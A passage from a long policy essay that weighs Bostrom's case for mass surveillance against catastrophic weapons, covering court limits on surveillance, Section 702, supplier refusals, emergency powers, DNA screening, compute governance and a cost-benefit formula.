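In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford respond to the objection that such limits might mean nothing in practice, because a compliant court could set the permitted number of matches high enough for the agencies to decrypt everything. They accept that this reasonably describes how surveillance works now, but argue that citizens could demand better. They offer their protocols as part of a bargain with democratic governments that agree to open laws and outside scrutiny.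 This is a fair answer for governments willing to restrain themselves, but Tabarrok is worried about governments that are not.

Finally, cryptography can stop curious employees and officials who want to break the rules quietly, but it can't control the police. A ruler can arrest his opponents without the key-holders' permission. He can also replace the system or install a second set of cameras next to the first, though that would take time and might alert people who could still resist him. So there are new ways to constrain state power, and Tabarrok's "certainly" doesn't apply to a panopticon that used them. His "probably" could still be right, because the protection would be weakest against the ruler he fears most.

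### Could citizens watch the watchers?

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and novelist David Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thinks cameras will spread whatever anybody does, so people should make sure they can also watch those who watch them.

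The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that this ignores differences in power. If a police officer demands to see your identity card, seeing his doesn't help you much, because only he has the power to arrest. Giving both sides the same information could even widen the gap, since the stronger side can do more with it. Brin replied that citizens have never been as powerful as their rulers, yet have held them to account by exposing what they do.

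Some evidence supports Brin. In May 2020 a teenager, Darnella Frazier, filmed the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police first described Floyd's death as a "medical incident", but a jury later convicted Chauvin of murder. The video mattered because prosecutors and a court were willing to act on it, which is Schneier's point. Recording alone may change little. In a trial with more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, DC, David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock found no detectable difference in use of force or complaints between officers who received body cameras and officers who did not.

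A panopticon open to everyone would also be dangerous. A violent man could track his former wife, and an attacker could watch virologists at work. A more limited version would let people see who had looked at their recordings, and when. Estonia already does something like this with many government records, so residents can see that an official has looked them up and ask why. Access logs would expose snooping by individuals, but they would do little to restrain a government that didn't mind people knowing.

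### What could courts require?

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as national security. Courts that apply a full proportionality test usually ask four questions:

- Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
- Can it help to achieve that aim?
- Would something less intrusive work as well?
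- Are the benefits great enough to justify the intrusion?

Preventing the destruction of civilization is a legitimate aim, and almost any intrusion could seem justified by comparison. If judges rejected a panopticon, it would therefore have to be because it wouldn't work or wasn't needed. A system that missed 80 of 8,000 attackers would hardly help against a pathogen that could kill billions in one release, and a cheap vaccine might make the system unnecessary. Judges would be right to consider both points, but they would probably depend on the government for secret evidence about the weapon and the alternatives.

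After Snowden's revelations, campaigners and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception of communications at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (May 2021), the court accepted that states may need bulk interception to find unknown threats, but ruled that they may use it only with "end-to-end safeguards". These include approval by a body independent of the government, checks on necessity and proportionality at each stage, and independent review afterwards.

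The court found that Britain's system had violated the right to privacy in three ways. A minister, rather than an independent body, had approved the warrants. The warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use. Analysts also needed no prior internal approval to use search terms connected with a particular person. The court found too little protection for journalists' confidential material as well. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque thought the ruling far too permissive and warned that it opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe.

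These requirements would rule out a panopticon that ministers could direct as they liked, but perhaps not every panopticon. The final judgment came almost eight years after the first applicants complained in 2013, and by then Britain had replaced the law. The court also can't force a government to obey. In 2015 it ruled against Russia's system for intercepting mobile phone calls, but Russia expanded its surveillance powers the following year and stopped being a party to the convention in 2022.

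### Section 702

The United States has spent longer trying to limit one surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress passed it in 2008 to let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A special court approves the programme's procedures each year. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with these foreigners, and the FBI can search the collection for information about an American without showing a judge probable cause.

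FBI analysts have improperly searched for political figures and people connected with the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 2021 Capitol riot, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed more than 278,000 improper searches, including one on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

By then the FBI had tightened its rules, in 2021 and 2022. Its software used to include the Section 702 collection automatically in many searches, but the FBI changed it so that agents had to choose to include the collection. Searches about Americans fell from almost three million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. A large part of the earlier figure came from a single investigation of foreign hackers, so the fall exaggerates the effect of the reforms. Even so, the new default seems to have prevented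 many searches. In 2024 Congress added further approval requirements, but a proposal to require warrants failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 tie.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the rules work now. Tuccille cites a "dramatic spike" in 2025 in searches classed as sensitive, which concern journalists and American political and religious organisations. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has sued for records of how often the FBI broke the rules. The FBI told the court that it had 39,650 pages that might be relevant, and planned to release the first 128 in August 2026. At 128 pages a month, the full release would take almost 26 years. The page count isn't a measure of how many violations there were, but Congress had to decide on renewal without seeing the records.

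Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, missing a renewal deadline for the first time in nearly two decades. A temporary extension had failed in the House, 198 to 218. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, welcomed the lapse in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026). Many members wanted stronger privacy protection, but the immediate obstacle was President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to support an extension until Trump withdrew the choice.

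Surveillance continued after the law lapsed because the court had approved the programme's procedures in March, and the law allows collection to continue until that approval runs out. Shutt, in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, gives that date as March 2027, about nine months after the lapse. Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned that companies might go to court and that collection could stop at least temporarily.

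Section 702 is therefore mixed evidence that the watchers can be constrained. A court exposed misuse, the FBI changed its software, and Congress eventually refused an extension, but these corrections took years and left the power largely intact. A similar delay in ending a panopticon could give a ruler nine months to use it against the people who had voted to end it. Ending it immediately would also be risky, because if an attacker could release a deadly pathogen on any day, civilization might not survive a gap in surveillance caused by a dispute over an appointment.

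### Could suppliers refuse?

Governments usually depend on private companies for surveillance, so the companies might be able to stop it. In spring 2026, some American telephone companies warned that they might stop collecting data if Section 702 lapsed, for fear of legal liability (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears*, 2026). But a company that refuses while the surveillance court's approval is still valid risks a fine of $250,000 a day (WBJB, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026). Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants stronger privacy protection, expected the court to order compliance quickly.

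A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested whether a supplier could refuse to cooperate when no law compelled it to. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said it did not intend to conduct illegal surveillance, and that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces used what they bought. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy data about people's movements and web browsing, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

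In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers that might help a foreign adversary. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance, and strengthened the wording after public criticism. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

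Anthropic's refusal made a private negotiation public and may have led to stricter terms in its rival's contract, but it did not deprive the government of advanced AI. Refusal can block the government only if every capable supplier refuses. If there were five suppliers, each independently 80 percent likely to refuse, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 33 percent. The government could also use a model that anyone can download, or train its own.

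The department's argument has some force too. Voters can't remove the head of a technology company, and a company that could veto a tyrannical panopticon could also veto one needed to stop a plague. Suppliers could be one useful check among several, particularly if they made their objections public, but it would be unwise to rely on them.

### Could the system stay switched off?

Bostrom accepts that a standby system, his "turnkey totalitarianism", would bring some of the harms of a working panopticon even while it was largely unused. The danger depends on how much work remains when the emergency comes. Cameras already installed in every home could start within minutes, whether the order came from a responsible government or the leader of a coup. If the government kept tags in warehouses, it might need months to distribute them. That would give people time to notice and resist a coup, but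 it would be too slow if somebody had just published an easy recipe for mass destruction. A government that prepared only designs, factories and laws would be slower still. A government that expects less warning therefore has to keep its system closer to ready, which also lets a tyrant use it sooner.

Designers could make it difficult to activate the system in secret. For example, each camera could have a shutter that only its wearer could open, so the government would have to ask everyone publicly to open theirs. But attackers would keep theirs closed. If 1 percent of people did the same out of fear, principle or forgetfulness, the police would have to deal with 80 million people. Alternatively, the system could require several key-holders to approve activation and renew it every 30 days. This would be safer than leaving the decision to one leader, but only if that leader could not replace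 the key-holders.

A system that stays switched off is also hard to test. Its operators would have little experience, and nobody would know how many false alarms it would produce in ordinary life. Trials with volunteers could help measure the false alarm rate. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, a trial with a million volunteers would produce about 100 false alarms a day, enough for a good estimate. Measuring how many determined attackers the system missed would be much harder, because they would be unlikely to volunteer.

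### Do temporary powers end?

Governments often keep the powers they take in an emergency. American presidents have declared more than 80 national emergencies under a 1976 law, and roughly half are still in force. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest of those still in force, over Iran, in November 1979. But most of these emergencies mainly authorise sanctions against foreigners, so they don't show how long Americans would tolerate having to wear a camera around their necks.

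Counterterrorism laws are a closer comparison. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, after the Irish Republican Army bombed pubs in Birmingham. Parliament kept renewing or replacing the act until it passed a permanent law in 2000. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and ended it two years later, after putting versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. In the United States, the Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020.

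Other emergency powers have ended much as planned. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments confined billions of people to their homes, and nearly every government later lifted its restrictions. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired on time or earlier. Lockdowns were expensive and affected everyone, and people could see when hospitals were no longer full. Counterterrorism surveillance, by contrast, is mostly invisible, and a year without an attack can mean either that the danger has passed or that the surveillance is working.

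As with a lockdown, the public might press for a panopticon to end, because nobody could forget that they were wearing a tag. But as with counterterrorism, people would see no clear sign that the danger had ended unless engineers developed a good defence, because anybody could still make the weapon.

Emergencies may also weaken the institutions that are supposed to end them. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times. Emergency powers may not have caused the decline, since a war or an economic crisis can damage democracy directly, and leaders who already want more power may be quicker to declare an emergency. The finding is concerning either way, because a panopticon would probably come into use during a severe crisis.

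An expiry date would at least require the system's supporters to win a majority to keep it, instead of requiring its opponents to win one to end it. If legislators voted every two years and each renewal had a 90 percent chance of passing, the system would have a 35 percent chance of surviving for 20 years. Requiring a two-thirds majority for renewal would make it harder for a government to keep the system for its own benefit, but it would also let just over a third of legislators end the protection while the weapon was still as easy to make.

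## Would something narrower than a panopticon be enough?

Governments would not need these safeguards if they could stop the attack without watching everybody. Before an attack can happen, somebody has to invent the technology, and the attacker has to learn how it works, get the materials and use them successfully. If people know about the danger in advance, they may know which step is hardest to get around, and a government could guard that step alone. Bostrom recommends several such measures but calls them partial, because each would protect against only some civilization-destroying technologies, and perhaps only for a while.

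### Not developing the technology

Bostrom rejects a halt to all research but thinks it can make sense to give up particular lines of it. His example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might need less energy and a smaller factory than existing methods. This could make nuclear bombs easier to build, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that.

He proposes a more general principle called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It could help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of invention matters. For example, a plague is much less dangerous if the vaccine already exists.

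The United States adopted a policy of this kind for high-risk biology in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes an article in which Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". These include dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. A government that pays for much of a country's biology can discourage such work without watching anyone at home. But it can't stop another country or a secret military programme like the Soviet one from doing it.

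Giving up a technology also fails when nobody recognises the danger beforehand, or when the benefits are so large that somebody goes ahead anyway. Bostrom expects giving up a technology mainly to delay the danger. A ten-year delay could prevent the disaster if a good defence is ten years away, but it only postpones the disaster if no defence is possible.

### The warning about mirror life

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, both would be reversed. Nobody has made one, but several laboratories can make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

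In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought that creating one was at least a decade away. They published a technical report of about 300 pages and recommended that nobody try to make one unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

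Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up her research on them, for which she had received a federal grant. In February 2025, participants at a biotechnology meeting in Asilomar, California, signed a statement against creating mirror life. Scientists discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Researchers still disagree about where to stop. For example, a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would make mirror medicines much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

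Before the warning, mirror life came close to what Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability, because well-meaning researchers were working towards it without recognising its danger. They discovered the danger by thinking about it, long before anyone could create mirror life. A panopticon would not have helped, since the researchers were working openly and no software would have flagged their work as dangerous.

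The case was unusually easy in some ways. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, most of them depended on public or charitable money, and mirror molecules could largely serve every valuable use of a complete mirror bacterium. The commitments are mostly voluntary and have held for less than two years. It would be harder to persuade people to give up a technology that was already earning money or winning wars.

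### Limiting information

Scientists can withhold a dangerous method, journals can decline to print it, and AI companies can train their chatbots not to explain it. This works best when few people know the method and others are unlikely to find it on their own.

Secrecy tends to fail as more people know the secret, even if nearly all of them are careful. If 100 people each have a 1 percent chance of publishing it, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. With 1,000 people, publication is practically certain. In a version of this problem that Bostrom calls the "unilateralist's curse", people share the same goals but judge a risk differently, and the least cautious of them decides for everyone.

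Some people will publish dangerous information on principle. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Its author, Howard Morland, believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. The government obtained a court order to stop the article, but dropped the case when a newspaper printed similar information. The leak did little harm because a hydrogen bomb still needs materials that hardly anyone can get. Publishing the recipe for Bostrom's easy bomb would be far more dangerous, because its materials would be easy to get.

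Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover the information. AI could shorten the delay that censorship provides. A company can update the filters on a chatbot it runs, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Controlling materials and equipment

Controls on materials have worked well against nuclear weapons because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are rare and hard to make. Biology has no equivalent ingredient, but anyone making a virus without a sample needs its genetic material, and most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American efforts to prevent the misuse of synthetic DNA back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private organisations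 developed software that companies could use voluntarily to check orders.

A DNA supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the supplier investigates who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to make it. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible companies, including his own, accept the cost and the lost sales, but a company that skips the checks may win the order.

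On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced voluntary guidance with a binding policy for researchers who receive federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main rules, which will take full effect in October 2027:

- Researchers with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
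- Those suppliers must verify their customers, check orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

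The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding it may not get. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, which National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) summarises, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NTI hopes Congress will pass one early in its next term.

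Other countries would have to act too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers. This is a much gentler way to get countries to join than sanctions or war, but it wouldn't influence a supplier that doesn't need those customers.

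The software also has weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign some proteins so that screening programs failed to recognise them. They tested this only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, which compares screening to maintenance that somebody has to keep paying for. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new American policy, welcome the policy but point out that it doesn't cover some equipment and methods. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will now screen everybody, which would make it harder for skilled people working alone to get what they need.

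*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 72 percent chance of being caught. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from one of them with no risk of being caught by screening, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information from attackers.

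A 72 percent success rate would be far too low for a weapon that could kill billions in one release. If ten people tried, the chance of stopping them all would be about 4 percent. Screening is most valuable as one barrier among several, and it places almost no burden on the billions of people who never order DNA.

Governments are also poor at finding dangerous material that doesn't pass through a supplier. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border officers have no standard procedure for identifying suspicious biological samples, and that the authorities have found unlicensed laboratories by accident. Better inspection would help, and it wouldn't require filming people at home.

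Bostrom considers controls on materials only a partial solution because some weapons might not require any rare materials. DNA suppliers are a useful bottleneck today because long pieces of DNA are still difficult to make. They would stop being one if anybody could easily build an unrestricted DNA synthesizer at home.

### Monitoring large computing facilities

The most powerful AI models have a similar bottleneck in computing power. Developers train them on many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that computing power is unusually easy to govern because large facilities are hard to hide, very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and regulators can count both the chips and the calculations they perform.

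A government worried about AI could therefore register large purchases of chips, inspect the biggest facilities and require developers to report major training runs. The European Union already requires developers to notify it when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would watch companies and machines, so ordinary people could still use their computers in private.

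Inspections would stop being narrow if dangerous models could be trained with little computing power. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²³ in under seven years, which about 100 powerful gaming cards could perform in four months. Inspectors would then have to check offices and garages as well as giant data centres.

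Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, so if a developer published a dangerous model, or somebody stole one, people might be able to run it on hardware that no inspector had registered. Models designed for biology can also be much smaller than the leading chatbots. If a dangerous model fitted on a laptop, the authorities could find it only by monitoring what everybody did on their laptops, which would be a large part of a panopticon.

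### Screening people with access

When a dangerous technology still requires special training or equipment, employers can check the people who have access to it and watch them at work. Bostrom suggests background checks, monitoring inside laboratories and better ways for whistleblowers to report colleagues.

Such monitoring could be very intensive and still affect few people. Camera tags for 10,000 laboratory workers would cost $1.4 million a year at Bostrom's price of $140 each, and the workers could take them off when they went home. They would also have chosen the job, whereas nobody could opt out of a worldwide panopticon.

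If the apocalyptic residual were as rare among those 10,000 workers as Bostrom guesses it is among people generally, the chance that even one of them belonged to it would be only about 1 percent. But if ten million people could use the technology, we would expect about ten willing attackers. Screening would then matter more but be much harder to do well.

Screening specialists can fail even when the group is small, as the anthrax letters of 2001 may show. Background checks find criminal records and obvious signs of extremism more easily than a grudge that develops later. They also do little about laboratories whose governments want the weapon. Bostrom considers screening only a partial solution because the period in which only specialists can use a technology may last just a few years, and because a single attacker whom the checks miss may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

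### Making protection cheaper than attack

It may be possible to limit the damage from an attack that can't be prevented. Tabarrok puts most of his hope in this, provided that protection is cheap enough compared with attack, as in his example of a $1 vaccine against a virus that costs $5 per infection.

Comparing the cost of protecting one person with the cost of harming one makes more sense for a poison than for a contagious virus, because a poisoner has to pay for every victim, while a virus spreads without further expense. If an attacker spent $100,000 on a single release, vaccinating eight billion people at $1 each would cost 80,000 times as much. The defenders could still win, because they also have vastly more money, and $8 billion is less than 0.01 percent of world GDP. The important question for a contagious weapon is therefore whether humanity can afford to protect nearly everyone.

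Tabarrok's reader raised a more serious difficulty about deployment. An attacker may need to use the weapon only once, in one place, while the defence has to work everywhere, all the time. Tabarrok had suggested that technology for transforming a planet's atmosphere would be less dangerous once people had settled other planets. The reader answered that somebody could use it before those settlements could survive on their own, even if both technologies had existed for years. But the reader also noted that far more people want to prevent such a disaster than to cause one.

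A vaccine might come too late to stop a disease worse than COVID-19. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first Western regulator authorised a vaccine eleven months later, which was extraordinarily fast. But suppose doctors detected a new pathogen after 100 infections, and infections doubled every week. If nothing slowed it down, it would reach everybody in about six months. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days. By then there would be about two million infections, and people would still have to manufacture and distribute billions of doses.

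Other defences could work before anyone knew what the pathogen was. A good reusable respirator, a tight-fitting mask with replaceable filters, costs roughly $30, so giving one to everyone in the world would cost $240 billion. If each lasted ten years, that would be $24 billion a year, about 2 percent of the yearly cost of the panopticon on Bostrom's figures, though replacement filters would add to it. But respirators don't help people who aren't wearing them because they haven't heard that there is an outbreak.

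Far-UVC light needs less cooperation. This ultraviolet light has such a short wavelength that it hardly penetrates living skin, but it can still kill bacteria and viruses in the air because they are so small. In a 2022 experiment, Ewan Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber. Five lamps reduced the number in the air by 98.4 percent while staying within an American limit for skin exposure. The experiment did not measure infections among people, who talk face to face and meet in many different rooms. Very few buildings have the lamps, which also produce some ozone.

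Early detection makes every other defence more useful. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. If infections doubled every three days, finding a pathogen when one person in 100,000 had it, instead of one in 1,000, would give about 20 more days of warning. AI may help. A start-up called Radical Numerics says its model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

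Several imperfect defences can together stop an epidemic. If each infected person would normally infect six others, respirators that cut transmission by 70 percent would reduce this to 1.8, and lights that halved the remainder would reduce it to 0.9. Each generation of infections would then be smaller than the last, and the outbreak would die out. But if only half of all buildings had the lights, the number would be about 1.35 and the epidemic would keep growing, which is why the reader's point about deployment matters so much.

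A long warning, which Tabarrok's premise allows, therefore favours protection, provided that governments use the time to install it, which they may not. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. These would also help against natural pandemics, so they could save many lives even if no attack ever came.

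Bostrom objects that a good defence may be much harder to develop than the weapon. For some weapons, the attacker might keep the advantage however far technology advances.

### Three proposals for avoiding the panopticon

Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up too quickly on steering technology. In Bostrom's urn model, each invention is a surprise, but real technologies depend on earlier ones, so Ćirković proposes mapping the possible technologies and the steps that lead to them. Researchers could combine expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models to find the dangerous branches, and then avoid developing the technologies that would destroy civilization. He compares the map to a mechanic's simplified picture of a car. The car's thousands of parts are a mystery to its owner, but the mechanic knows how they fit together and which are likely to fail.

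He admits that the map might be too complex to draw, especially if the worst dangers come from a technology's effects on society, but replies that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, thought that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. But a few famous mistakes don't show that this task is possible, and a mechanic, unlike anyone drawing this map, has usually seen many similar cars break down. The proposal's main weakness is that a map detailed enough to show scientists what to avoid would also show attackers where to look, so somebody would have to keep it secret. The warning about mirror life shows that a small part of such a map can be useful when the danger is still far beyond any attacker's abilities.

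Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wants people to develop defensive technologies faster, including vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and better ways to check information. He prefers defences that people can use without obeying a central authority, because he fears a world government as well as a catastrophe. His view is close to Tabarrok's, except that Buterin thinks some technologies deserve much more encouragement than others.

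Such protection is hard to fund. Clean air in a railway station protects people who never paid for it, so companies have too little reason to provide it. Nielsen points out that neither Buterin nor Bostrom solves the problem of making protection profitable, though he likes Buterin's efforts to find new ways of financing such public goods. Even Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralised protection, sees a possible need for central control of one bottleneck, industrial AI chips. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that these chips might run only if international bodies approved them every week, so that the world could pause AI in an emergency.

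Nielsen considers taxing AI companies for the harm they cause, much as a carbon tax charges polluters. This could work for everyday harms that regulators can measure. But no company could pay for the damage after civilization was destroyed, so the government would have to tax the risk beforehand, and nobody knows how large that risk is.

He also asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while protecting liberty at least as well as today's societies do. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible. He is encouraged that existing systems are poorly designed, because there should be many ways to improve them. They usually have little outside oversight, seldom divide the work among people with different motives, and face no effective competition. He notes that Apple knows far more about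 him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet seems to have done much less harm.

However, Apple can't arrest its customers, and it can lose them to other companies. A system that had to stop attacks would need police and probably a monopoly. Nielsen leaves the design for later work, so his proposal is a goal rather than something anyone could build now. If somebody achieved it, the result might still be a panopticon, though a much better one. He suspects there are other solutions, but he has not decided which is most promising.

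### The case that remains

Narrow measures can reinforce each other. Suppose DNA screening stopped 70 percent of attackers, laboratory checks stopped half of the rest, and vaccines and other defences contained 90 percent of the remaining releases. Only 1.5 percent of attempts would then lead to disaster. If ten people tried, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether would be 86 percent, close to the 90 percent chance under a panopticon that stopped 99 percent of attackers. This estimate assumes that failures are independent, which may be too optimistic, because a pathogen that defeated the vaccine once would do so every time.

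The same measures would almost certainly fail against 8,000 capable attackers. They are therefore best suited to biology as it is today, when few people have the skills and most of those who do depend on laboratories and suppliers.

Narrower measures would be nearly useless against Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb, because making it takes no rare ingredient or special skill, and no vaccine or mask protects a city from a nuclear explosion. A biological weapon would be as hard to stop only if it were cheap and simple to make from ordinary materials, required no purchase that a supplier would notice, and spread too fast or too stealthily for any affordable defence. Nobody has shown whether such a pathogen is possible.

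Some of the features that defeat narrow measures would also make a panopticon less effective. If a bomb were easy to make, for example, the police might not reach the person assembling it in time. A panopticon would clearly work better than narrow measures only against a weapon that an attacker could make without passing any guarded bottleneck, but that took long enough to prepare and looked suspicious enough on camera for someone to stop him.

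## Under what conditions would surveillance be the better choice?

Even if only mass surveillance could stop a weapon, it would not be the better choice unless the devastation it prevented outweighed its burdens and the new dangers it created. A formula can illustrate how these factors relate, but neither Bostrom nor Tabarrok proposes it, and its values are assumptions.

### A break-even comparison

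- *p* is the chance of devastation if governments use the best narrower measures.
- *e* is the share of that chance that a panopticon would remove.
- *D* is the loss from devastation.
- *C* is the burden of running the panopticon honestly, after subtracting ordinary benefits such as lower crime.
- *t* is how much the panopticon raises the chance of a permanent tyranny.
- *T* is the loss from such a tyranny.
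- *w* is how much the panopticon itself raises the chance of devastation, for example by provoking a war.

Surveillance is the better choice if:

*e* × *p* × *D* > *C* + *t* × *T* + *w* × *D*

The left side is the devastation the panopticon is expected to prevent, and the right side is the harm it is expected to do. Let *D* be 1, so that everything else is measured in devastations. Let *C* be 0.02, which is roughly what people would lose if the panopticon made everyone's life 1 percent less valuable for 12 years. To begin with, let *w* be zero.

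Suppose first that devastation has a 90 percent chance of happening and that the panopticon would remove nine-tenths of that chance, or 81 percentage points. The burden of running it is equivalent to 2 of those points, which leaves a benefit of 79. If the tyranny would be exactly as bad as the devastation, surveillance is the better choice as long as it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 79 percentage points.

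Now suppose devastation has only a 10 percent chance of happening, and the panopticon would halve that chance. This would be a reduction of 5 percentage points, but the running cost would offset 2 of them. Surveillance would then be the worse choice if it raised the chance of tyranny by more than 3 points.

The table shows how the limit changes if the tyranny is worse. As before, a regime that halved the value of everyone's life would do as much harm as one devastation every 12 years.

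| Loss from tyranny | Limit on *t* for the likely threat | Limit on *t* for the unlikely threat |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 (12 years) | 79 points | 3 points |
| *T* = 5 (60 years) | 16 points | 0.6 points |
| *T* = 83 (1,000 years) | 1 point | 0.04 points |

The danger that the panopticon itself causes a disaster also matters much more when the threat is unlikely. If forcing countries to join raised the chance of a devastating war by 3 points, that alone would cancel the benefit against the unlikely threat, but it would only lower the limit for the likely one from 79 points to 76.

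People can easily overestimate *e* because it is the share of the danger that the system removes, not the share of attackers it catches. If 8,000 people tried to release a pathogen and one release were enough to destroy civilization, a system that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight, so it would remove almost none of the danger.

### Which loss is worse?

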